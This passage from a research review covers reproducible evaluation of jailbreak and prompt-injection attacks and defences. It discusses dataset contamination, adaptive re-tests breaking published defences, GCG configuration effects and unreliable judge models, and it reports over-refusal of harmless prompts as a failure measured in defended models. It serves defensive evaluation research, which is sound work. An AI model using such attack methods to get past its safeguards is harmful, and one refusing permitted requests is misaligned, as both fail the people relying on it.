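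Testing on a subset also saves the first study compute but creates extra work for all the later ones. To compare a new defence with the old results, a later team must run the older methods again on the new selection, and sometimes retrain models. Beyer and colleagues put GCG at 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt at its default settings, so repeating it on 50 prompts takes 12.8 million. PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes prompts for another, needs less compute but can still take about 60,000 passes per prompt. If the original package gave an identifier and a verdict for each prompt, a later team could often compare results on the shared prompts without re-running the older methods, provided that the rest of the set-up matched.

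Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results on the full dataset. For cases where that costs too much, they ask the makers of new datasets to publish small fixed subsets for development and testing, so that everyone who uses a subset uses the same prompts.

### Checking that harmful prompts are harmful

Documenting a split well is of little use if the prompts don't belong in it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 base prompts from the comparison by Chu and colleagues, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. Models often answered these prompts without any attack. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the plain prompts succeeded on the first try, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. These rates could mean that the models were very unsafe or that the prompts were not harmful.

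The prompts were a large part of the problem. In the adult content category, one prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps. For the "political activities" category, Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten prompts with OpenAI's usage policy and judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and not break it for two. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Because complying would clearly break the policy for at most one of the ten prompts, that success rate is weak evidence of whether the models break the ban.

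People can disagree about what counts as "borderline", and policies change, so another team might classify some of the seven differently. This is a reason for a package to include the policy text and, for each prompt, the clause that an answer would break. A very high success rate for plain prompts is a warning sign that researchers can easily check for before they run any attack.

Harmless prompts need the same audit. Beyer and colleagues contrast a plainly innocent question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops with a request for help writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt in order to learn the warning signs. A developer might reasonably want its model to refuse the second request, so counting that refusal as an error would be unfair. Beyer and colleagues find XSTest clear but small, while larger sets contain either too few difficult prompts or too many ambiguous ones.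 They suggest extending XSTest or adopting part of CoCoNot, a newer dataset with 1,306 similar examples. A larger set should be practical here, because measuring over-refusal takes only one response per prompt.

JailbreakBench pairs each harmful behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a question about businesses that have misused donations. A defence that merely reacts to certain words will refuse both. Paired prompts belong in the same data split. Otherwise, a defence could be trained on the question about misused donations and then tested on the fake charity request, a topic already covered in its training.

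### Prompts the model has already seen

Researchers control their own data splits but not the data a model's developer trains on. Public test prompts that enter safety training can inflate a model's safety score, a problem called contamination. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a team that tests two versions of a system on the same benchmark, unaware that the developers trained the newer version on it. The comparison is invalid even though the team follows the same procedure both times.

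Contamination can happen without bad faith. Chao and colleagues offer their published jailbreaks as an initial dataset for training models to resist attack. Training on them may well make models safer, but it also makes them less useful as a test, because the trained models can look safer than they are. In tests of dangerous skills, a model that has memorised the answers instead looks more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is.

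Benchmark authors can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that model developers can find those files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers look for the string, and copies of the prompts elsewhere may lack it. Another precaution is a date cut-off, which restricts the test to items that appeared after the model's training data ends. Some organisations keep the test set secret, which makes outside checking harder.

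EVMbench shows the limits of the first two. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released it in February 2026. It tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that often control money. The flaws came from 40 past audits, most of them public.

On 2 March 2026, OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart contract auditor, published a review of the dataset. It pointed out that most of the audits dated from 2024 and 2025, while the best-performing models had training data running to mid to late 2025, so the models had probably seen the audit reports. EVMbench blocks web access during the test and contains a canary string, but neither removes what a model learned from reports that were already public. OpenZeppelin did not test whether any model had memorised a report, and it acknowledged that having seen a report does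 not necessarily enable a model to find the flaw.

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tried a date cut-off. They estimated that about 36 of the 40 code repositories predated August 2025, and collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the tested models to have trained on them.

| | EVMbench tasks | Later thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Best detection score in the re-evaluation | 47.5% | 65% |
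| Exploitation | 72.2%, the best score reported with the benchmark | No success in 110 attempts |

The new exploitation task was much stricter, so the fall in scores is not clear evidence of memorisation. Agents had no hints, worked from a copy of the real blockchain and had to end with a profit. Detection scores generally rose, although one agent's fell from 37.5% to 30.0%. Each new task also contained exactly one flaw, whereas the old ones often contained several. The cut-off removed contamination, but with so many other changes, Peng and colleagues could not show how much contamination had affected the old results. That would require old and new items of matched difficulty. Their 22 cases are now public, so they will not be safe for testing models trained later.

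OpenZeppelin also checked whether the listed flaws were real. It concentrated on audits after August 2025, where memorisation was least likely, and found four flaws listed as serious that nobody could exploit. One was that a trader could collect two refunds by cancelling the same order twice, but the second cancellation would fail because the first erases the trader's address from the order and the code rejects any order without one. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has an interest in the matter, but anyone who can read the code can check its argument.

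All four flaws came from code for Tempo, a new blockchain. Recent material is less likely to be in a model's training data, but fewer people may have had time to find mistakes in it. On a list of 120 flaws, an agent that correctly ignored four false entries could lose up to 3.3 points from its detection score.

Sources disagree even on the number of flaws in EVMbench. OpenZeppelin and Peng and colleagues both describe 120, and Peng and colleagues quote a best exploitation score of 72.2%. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives 117 flaws and a best score of 71.0%, with no explanation of the difference. Without a version number beside each score, a reader can't tell whether the two percentages refer to the same tasks.

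### What the data file should contain

For the invented defence, one row of the data file might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | fraud-017 | Match this prompt with its verdicts, here and in later studies |
| Family and template | Family 9, no template | Confirm that no family or template crosses a split |
| Split | Final test | Compare the five lists for overlap |
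| Source and date | Named collection, version 2, public since March 2025 | Judge whether a model could have trained on it |
| Licence | MIT | Find out whether they may copy and share it |
| Policy clause | Clause 4(b) | Check that an answer would break the policy |
| Human labels | Violation, three raters out of three | See which prompts people disagree about |
| Harmless partner | fraud-017-h | Test whether the defence refuses the topic or the harm |

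Existing datasets supply only some of these fields. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 prompt collections, records JailbreakBench's sources and its permissive MIT licence. It also notes that the benchmark includes human labels for choosing a judge, but no figure for how well raters agreed on each prompt.

The file needs a selection rule that someone else could follow, such as "one prompt from each family, then a random 200, with this random seed". The researchers should list every prompt they excluded and why, because dropping prompts after seeing the results is an easy way to improve a score. They should also publish a version number and a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. If they later correct a label, they should release a new version and keep the old one available, since the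 reported 30% and 20% were calculated from the old version.

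## Defended models and attack code

The 20% in the invented example describes one attack, whereas a claim that the defence is robust covers every attack that the threat model allows. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of those attacks, and $\alpha(a)$ the ASR of attack $a$ against the defended model. Calling the defence robust at 20% amounts to claiming that

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \alpha(a) \le 0.20$$

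The researchers' own attack, $a_0$, gave $\alpha(a_0) = 0.20$. Ignoring sampling error, the maximum of $\alpha$ is at least 0.20, but re-running $a_0$ cannot establish an upper bound.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Nobody can try every attack, so the best available evidence is that capable people tried hard to break the defence and failed. Random testing is a poor substitute because a system that fails on one input in a billion has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests. People who have worked hard on a defence are also badly placed to judge it, since they easily assume that it works.

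Outsiders must be able to attack the defence themselves, so they need the defended model, either as weights or through an interface that stays the same during the test. They also need the defence code with its thresholds, because a filter that blocks anything scoring above 0.5 is a different defence from one that blocks anything above 0.9. Finally, they need the same model without the defence, to measure how much the defence helps. For example, if a new attack succeeds on 60% of goals with the defence and 95% without it, the defence helped against that attack, but it didn't if both figures are 60%.

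A defence can make a model more vulnerable to attack, which is detectable only by comparison with an undefended baseline. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the prompts raised the attack success rate (ASR) on the open model Mistral-7B above the undefended rate. The experiment used one response per prompt and no fixed random seed, so the rise may be due to chance.

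Carlini and colleagues argue that a robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should hold up even when the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A package can therefore leave out the key but not the mechanism. To refute the claim, critics have to attack within the stated threat model, though an attack that needs more access may still be useful research.

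### How adaptive testing became the norm

These rules come from research on image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the model mislabels it. Strong attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness. Its attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, within the threat model stated in each defence's paper.

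One of the two defences that did not rely on this effect trained the classifier on attacked images. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, and its paper's claims held up. Athalye and colleagues released their re-implementations of the defences along with the attacks, so later researchers could test both.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues advise that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because people tuned those attacks and settings against earlier defences. They also ask researchers to release their code and trained models. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though each defence's authors had already tried adaptive attacks. An adaptive test by a defence's own authors is therefore better than none, but it doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

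In the same year, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, described in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks that need no tuning, so authors can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, followed. Both could set a minimum standard because researchers had agreed on how much an attacker may change an image. Beyer and colleagues point out that no such agreement exists for text.

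### Re-tests of language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations argued that testing of language-model defences had become worse than it was in image research a decade earlier. They said most researchers reuse fixed lists of old attacks or run general-purpose attacks on small budgets. They re-tested 12 published defences using computer search, trained attack models and a competition with over 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers mostly reported rates near zero.

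Some defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The table gives results for prompt injection on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for agents. The fixed attack uses one standard template, and the search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search (GPT-5 Mini) |
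|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a paper that used only the fixed attack could have reported PIGuard and MELON as perfect defences. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack scored 0% with every defence and also without one, so its results there can't show whether any defence works. The search did better than the fixed attack both because it made more attempts and because its attempts were better.

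The results suggest that some defences help. Spotlighting, which marks trusted text so that the model gives it more weight, lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the rate again, but they did not test this. They also report that results vary considerably between runs of the search, and there were only 80 scenarios. PIGuard was the most resistant filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

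The other results are similar. The MetaSecAlign paper reported an ASR of 2% for its model, which is trained to ignore injected instructions, but the search reached 96%. For jailbreaks, the re-tests reached 98% against RPO, which adds an optimised prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method. Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand. They warn against ranking the 12 defences because the benchmarks differ.

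Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, which is open to dispute. A company might reasonably want a filter that stops casual attackers, and they accept that filters are useful for this. They also gave the search each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. If a defence is meant to stop only attackers without that score, this part of the test does not refute it. But human attackers with limited information also got past every defence they faced. In 29 scenarios that allowed a comparison, the human participants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%.

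### What access to the defence made possible

MELON detects injected instructions by running the agent a second time with a hidden prompt. On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the search for attacks had a 76% success rate when the attacker did not know how MELON works, and 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the implementation. A test that kept the code secret would have understated the success rate by 19 points.

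*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-tested a defence that examines a model's internal activity and flags a prompt when two scores both exceed their thresholds. The original evaluation had reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% in some settings, including against an attack modified to evade the defence. Derya and Sunar reached an ASR of up to 53.4% against the detector and up to 30.7% against the full system. They also recalibrated the defence with between 10 and 50 examples, which showed that the weakness didn't come from one unlucky choice of thresholds. They describe a similar case in which Schwinn and Geisler broke both released Circuit Breakers models with a 100% success rate after changing three things about the attack used in the original Circuit Breakers evaluation. That attack needs access to the model's internals, so it would have been impossible if the weights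 had been private.

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement defence. Their own best attack succeeds against it only 7% of the time and takes 13 times the resources. JBShield had the same kind of evidence behind it before they broke it. They say they will release their code only after peer review, so nobody else can use it yet to test the replacement.

Without a package, access to a defence depends on its authors' goodwill. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), another re-test of image defences, thanks the defences' authors for sharing their code and answering questions. Authors who have moved to other work or dislike the result may not help in either way.

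*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Two families of automated attack succeeded on 2.72% of requests for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newest, Fable 5.1. The institute found that most of the remaining successes came from "adaptive" attacks, by which it means attacks that proceed by repeated revision, not attacks designed against a particular safeguard. The percentages are therefore lower bounds. Outsiders usually can't switch off a hosted model's safeguards, so they have no undefended baseline and can't tell how much each safeguard contributes.

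### One attack in six configurations

A weak result may also mean the attack is not working properly. The range of 71% to 85% mentioned earlier comes from Beyer and colleagues, who ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first 100 HarmBench prompts. They counted an attack as successful if any prompt from the 250 search steps worked. Each row after the first changes one setting from the reference configuration.

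| Configuration | ASR |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat template with its system prompt, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Default chat template from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a widely used version of the attack | 78% |
| Token filter that allows characters outside the basic English set | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

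The chat template marks the turns of the conversation. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token filter discards attack strings that a user could not send. The number of bits determines how precisely the computer stores the model's weights. Beyer and colleagues describe all six configurations as honest efforts that a researcher might make.

With 100 prompts and one figure per configuration, chance could explain the smaller gaps, such as 77% against 73%, but it is very unlikely to explain the 30-point drop when the system prompt was removed. Researchers who accidentally left out the system prompt only in the defended run could report a large improvement from a defence that did nothing.

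Some errors in attack code don't show up in the printed text. Llama 2, for example, begins each reply with an invisible space token. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG's success rate was 91% when the attack code accounted for this token and 63% when it didn't. Such a bug makes any defence tested against the attack look stronger than it is.

The opposite error occurs when an attack relies on token sequences that no typed text can produce. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolkit from the same Munich group, reports that older tools fail to filter out some of these sequences. Across 3,000 runs of GCG, the toolkit's filter caught 2% more of them, affecting 94% of the runs.

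To re-run an attack fairly, a reader therefore needs a record of:

- the full chat template, including anything it inserts automatically, such as the current date
- the system prompt used in each run, or a statement that there was none
- the token filter, and whether the final test started from text that a user could type
- the numerical precision of the weights
- the attack's starting point, target reply, number of steps and random seed
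- the version of every program that generated responses

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* gives the version of the software that ran its judge but not of the software that generated the responses. The AdversariaLLM toolkit avoids several of these gaps by saving the exact tokens sent to the model at every step. The record includes the template, the system prompt and any inserted date, even if the researchers did not note them separately.

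### What to release with an attack

An attack paper should come with the code and every parameter, including those left at their defaults. It should also explain how the researchers chose the parameters and which prompts they used to do so. Where publication is safe, the package should include the final attack string for each base prompt. Readers can then test the same model again without repeating a compute-intensive search.

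JailbreakBench stores attack strings alongside its leaderboard (Robey, 2024, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*). These strings are useful for checking the original result, but replaying them against a new defence is the same kind of fixed test that made PIGuard and MELON look perfect.

The package should also include failed attempts. Without them, readers can't calculate the success rate or check whether two attacks fail on the same goals. The researchers should also report how many queries and how much time and computation each attack used. The AdversariaLLM toolkit records the resources used to find an attack prompt separately from those used to sample replies to it. The distinction matters because GCG uses almost all its resources on the search, while an attack that simply tries many variations uses them on sampling replies.

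### What to add for a defence

Researchers who propose a defence should release all of this for the attacks they ran, along with the defended and undefended models, the defence code and its thresholds. They should describe every adaptive attack they tried, including those that failed, so that others don't waste time on the same ideas.

*EVA* (2026), a paper on a defence that edits the model, reports that one attack on LLaVA, a model that also reads images, succeeded 63.5% of the time before the edit and never after it. An adaptive version of the attack then succeeded 12.5% of the time against the edited model. Together, these figures show how much the defence helped and what the easier test missed. In the tests on text models, the adaptive attacks kept the settings used against the undefended model. Equal settings make the comparison fair, but Carlini and colleagues would also want the attack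 tuned to the defence. The package should contain results for both the equal-settings and the tuned attacks, because they measure different things.

Attacks of a kind not used in training the defence are also worth testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, distinguishes these held-out attacks, which test whether the protection extends beyond familiar attacks, from adaptive attacks, which test whether the defence has only moved the weakness elsewhere.

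Authors should check that the attack was working before trusting a low ASR. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs for image classifiers. The right-hand column, which is not from their paper, adapts four of these signs to language models.

| Warning sign for images | Possible equivalent for language models |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | A short search beats a longer one of the same kind |
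| An attacker without the model's internals beats one who has them | An attacker who sees only replies beats one who has the weights |
| Random guessing finds what the attack misses | Repeating the plain request succeeds where the attack fails |
| Allowing bigger changes does not raise success | A larger attempt budget does not raise success |

When an attack that only reads a model's replies beats a gradient-based attack, the gradient-based attack may be broken, but this sign is less reliable for language models. Nasr and colleagues find gradient-based attacks on text unreliable in general, so the reply-only attack may do better even when nothing is broken. The most useful check is to run the attack code on the undefended model. If it can't reach its published success rate there, its failure on the defended model is only weak evidence that the defense works.

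The package also needs results on ordinary tasks and over-refusal, since a model can keep its general abilities but refuse harmless requests far more often. Beyer and colleagues found that many defence papers report only capability tests. For the invented defence, the researchers should run both tests at the threshold that produced the 20%. Otherwise they could report a low ASR from a strict filter and good performance from a lenient one.

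### Shared toolkits or custom code

Many of these discrepancies would disappear if every group used the same tested attack code. HarmBench and JailbreakBench offer standard implementations, but many researchers still write their own. In the experience of Beyer and colleagues, the shared toolkits are inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn. The toolkits also use one interface for different models, which can hide errors such as a misplaced space token. Beyer and colleagues found that even HarmBench and nanoGCG often failed to remove impossible attack strings.

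A bug in a shared toolkit may affect every paper that uses it. Comparisons between those papers may still be valid if the bug affects all models equally, but the space-token error depends on the model, so it could also distort rankings. Groups that write their own code are unlikely to make the same mistake, but then it is unclear whether a difference in ASR comes from the defence or the code.

AdversariaLLM is the Munich group's attempt at a better toolkit, with 12 attacks and corrected templates. Its results can still vary slightly between machines, and its first version did not directly support defences added around a model. Six of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are filters or detection procedures of this kind.

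Maintenance is another problem. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 tools and found that only five had code changes in the previous 180 days. The median time before a tool went 180 days without changes was about 3.4 years. An inactive tool may still work, but it may not run with newer models or include newer attacks. Beyer and colleagues say that academia gives researchers little credit for maintaining such software.

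The sensible compromise is to use a shared toolkit for the standard attacks and custom code for the adaptive ones. The standard attacks make papers comparable, but their failure should never count as proof of robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact release or commit (a saved state of the code), because the same tool name can refer to different software a year later. Researchers should also save the exact input to the model, so that others can find a toolkit's errors without trusting the toolkit.

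## Grading scripts and judge models

The grading script is often the only full record of what the researchers counted as a success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest borrowed one from earlier work or left the definition to the judge.

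### From saved responses to a score

Many scripts begin by shortening or filtering the responses. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded only the first 512 tokens of each response. This saves money, but the judge misses any harmful detail or reversal that comes later. Some scripts also remove broken output. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the Generation Exploitation team had to filter out responses made up entirely of end-of-text or unknown-word markers, because its judge flagged them as harmful. The script should show whether a filtered response counts as a failure or is excluded from the denominator.

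If the attack produced several responses to one goal, the script must also choose which to grade. Nguyen and colleagues used a different rule for each of their three judges. The refusal-phrase check counted the attack as a success if at least one response contained no refusal phrase. For the trained classifier, a separate model picked one response to grade. The judge with a scoring guide graded every response, and the script kept the highest score.

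The judge's prompt determines what text the judge receives and how it handles doubtful cases. A judge that is given only the response may flag a refusal for mentioning bombs, as OpenAI's moderation service did in tests by Wan and colleagues. The judge's version also matters, including the numerical precision of its weights. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compressed a classifier to 4 bits and found that it gave the same verdict as the original on 98.7% of responses.

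The grading script has to extract a verdict from the judge's reply. Gao told three language models to answer "Yes" or "No", then read only the first token of each reply. A script like this needs a rule for what to record if a reply begins with other words, such as "The response".

Other judges give scores, which the script must combine. A widely used formula comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their judge is a language model that decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The script rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them:

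$$\text{score} = (1-r)\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s-1}{4}+\frac{c-1}{4}\right) = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success. A response rated 3 for both qualities scores exactly 0.5 and fails, but it would pass if the script used "at least 0.5". The rescaling matters even more, because without it the lowest possible average for a non-refusal would be 1, and every non-refusal would pass. Nguyen and colleagues found that the equation in the thesis behind their paper omits the rescaling, and they say the code still needs checking.

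Moving the threshold can change the result considerably. With one judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got an ASR of 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. With another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, ASR varied only from 5.6% to 6.2% across thresholds, because most scores were close to 0 or 10.

Judge models sometimes return no verdict. *GuidedBench* used judges with relatively loose safety restrictions because stricter models often refused to grade harmful text, which left gaps in the data. More recently, *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 returned no verdict on 8 of 200 responses. ASR changes by four percentage points depending on whether the script counts those eight as successes or failures. The missing verdicts are probably not random, since a judge is more likely to refuse the most harmful text.

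Finally, the script aggregates the scores. *GuidedBench* reports the average share of a checklist that each response completes and calls this the attack success rate (ASR). If every response completed half its checklist, the ASR would be 50%, but a script that counted only scores above 0.5 as successes would report 0%.

### What each kind of judge measures

The simplest judges search for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and count everything else as a success. They are free, fast and perfectly repeatable, but they don't measure whether the model helped.

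Checking only for refusals can make a jailbreak look more effective than it is, as Souly and colleagues found when they tried to reproduce an attack on GPT-4. An earlier paper had reported a 43% attack success rate from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, and had printed part of a response that appeared to begin bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues ran the attack and read the full responses, most were vague or incoherent and contained nothing an attacker could use. They argue that many jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more compliant. A judge that only looks for refusals does not detect the loss of capability.

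A trained classifier is a model that other researchers have trained to label text as harmful or harmless. If its weights are public, anyone can run the same version for years. But it applies the definition of harm it was trained on. OpenAI's moderation service has no category for misinformation, and in the tests by Wan and colleagues, 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed were answers to requests for misinformation.

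A language model that grades with a written rubric is easier to adapt. *GuidedBench* has a separate checklist for each of its 200 questions, with an average of 4.3 items covering the facts and steps that a useful answer would need. Three judge models agreed with one another much more closely when they used the checklists than when they used older grading methods, and the variance between them fell by at least 76%. The checklists make the grading more consistent, but the judges could still agree on a wrong grade.

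The best attack in *GuidedBench* had an attack success rate of only about 30%, while the original papers for some of the tested attacks reported over 90%. Stricter grading explains only part of this gap. The benchmark also gives partial credit and uses new questions, chosen because the tested models refused them without an attack.

Human readers can apply a written policy directly, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wan and colleagues add that labellers can only judge what they can check. Someone who can program can tell whether malicious code would run, but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

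To compare automated judges with people, Souly and colleagues hired five labellers to rate 1,361 responses from 17 jailbreak methods and four models. The table gives some of the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Bias is the judge's average score minus the human one, and rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the 17 methods matches the human ranking.

| Judge | Bias | Average error, all responses | Average error, where people scored above 0 | Rank correlation |
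|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI moderation | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| GPT-4 with a harm scale | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |

The check for refusal phrases tended to rank the worse jailbreaks higher. The StrongREJECT judges did well overall, though their own developers ran the comparison. Much of their overall advantage came from recognising harmless responses. The advantage was much smaller on responses that people considered at least slightly harmful, where GPT-4 with a simple harm scale had a lower average error than the StrongREJECT classifier.

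Nguyen and colleagues show how much these differences can affect a ranking of attacks. They tested each attack on 50 goals against three models, for 150 cases per attack. The table shows how many of these each grading procedure counted as successes.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Rubric judge (Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
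| DeepInception | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Persuasive prompts | 93 | 10 | 79 |

Translation ranked first among the study's eight attacks under the two simpler procedures and last under the rubric judge. No procedure was consistently the strictest, since the classifier counted 94 successes for translation and none for DeepInception. Without human labels for the individual responses, it is impossible to tell from the counts which judge was wrong in each case.

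### Audits against human labels

Gao tested four judges on 596 responses from the HarmBench classifier's validation set, using the majority vote of three human labellers as the reference. Precision is the share of responses the judge marked as successes that the human majority also marked as successes. Recall is the share of the human majority's successes that the judge also marked as successes. The last column is calculated from these figures.

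| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | about 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | about 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | about 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | about 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | about 3% |

The responses were the same in every row. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision of the four judges, but its labels would have given a rate less than a fifth of the true one, so high precision alone does not make a judge trustworthy. The three language models were small, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so larger models with better prompts might do much better. The classifier also had an advantage because this dataset was built to validate it.

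The judge can also change which model looks safer. Wan and colleagues ran the GCG attack against two Llama models and had one researcher label all 1,040 responses. Under those labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it missed many of Llama 3's answers to misinformation requests. OpenAI's moderation service gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals. Only the moderation service's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but two papers that each used one of these automated judges could have reached opposite conclusions.

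High agreement would have hidden these errors. Human labelers marked only 48 of the 1,040 responses as successes, so a judge that rejected every response would have agreed with them 95.4% of the time but had a kappa of 0. The eight judges in the study had kappas from 0.21 to 0.81.

Commercial testing has the same problem. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, a popular open-source tool that runs batches of attacks on a model and reports success rates. Most of Garak's built-in judges match words or patterns. The paper compared them with a language model judging the same responses. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of those categories.

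They then used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference. The built-in judges matched it 72% of the time and the language model matched it 89% of the time, although the built-in judges did better in four of the 22 categories. These "accuracy" figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, not with people. To check GPT-5.2, one of the researchers labelled 200 responses and agreed with it on 93%.

Erez and colleagues say that the choice of judge can move reported success rates by up to 33 points in either direction. This range is a worst case because they base it on how often two judges disagree, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel when a script adds up the verdicts.

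### The coin-flip result

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026, ICML) is the most pessimistic audit of judge models. It covers five attack methods on four open models and uses 6,642 human labels. Four published judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests. Neither changing the threshold nor averaging several judges fixed the problem for the judges examined.

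They attribute this to researchers validating judges on ordinary text, while attacks produce distorted text from models new to the judge. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, also accumulated false successes. On one small model, it had the highest attack success rate before correction for these and the lowest afterwards.

Schwinn and colleagues first ran the StrongREJECT classifier on all the responses and had people label only the ones it flagged. This saved a lot of labelling, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal. But it also removed the easy cases, so the headline result does not mean that judges get half of all verdicts wrong. Nobody looked for harmful responses among those the classifier had cleared, so the number of successful attacks it missed is unknown. The study's corrections can therefore only lower an attack success rate, even where the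 true rate might be higher.

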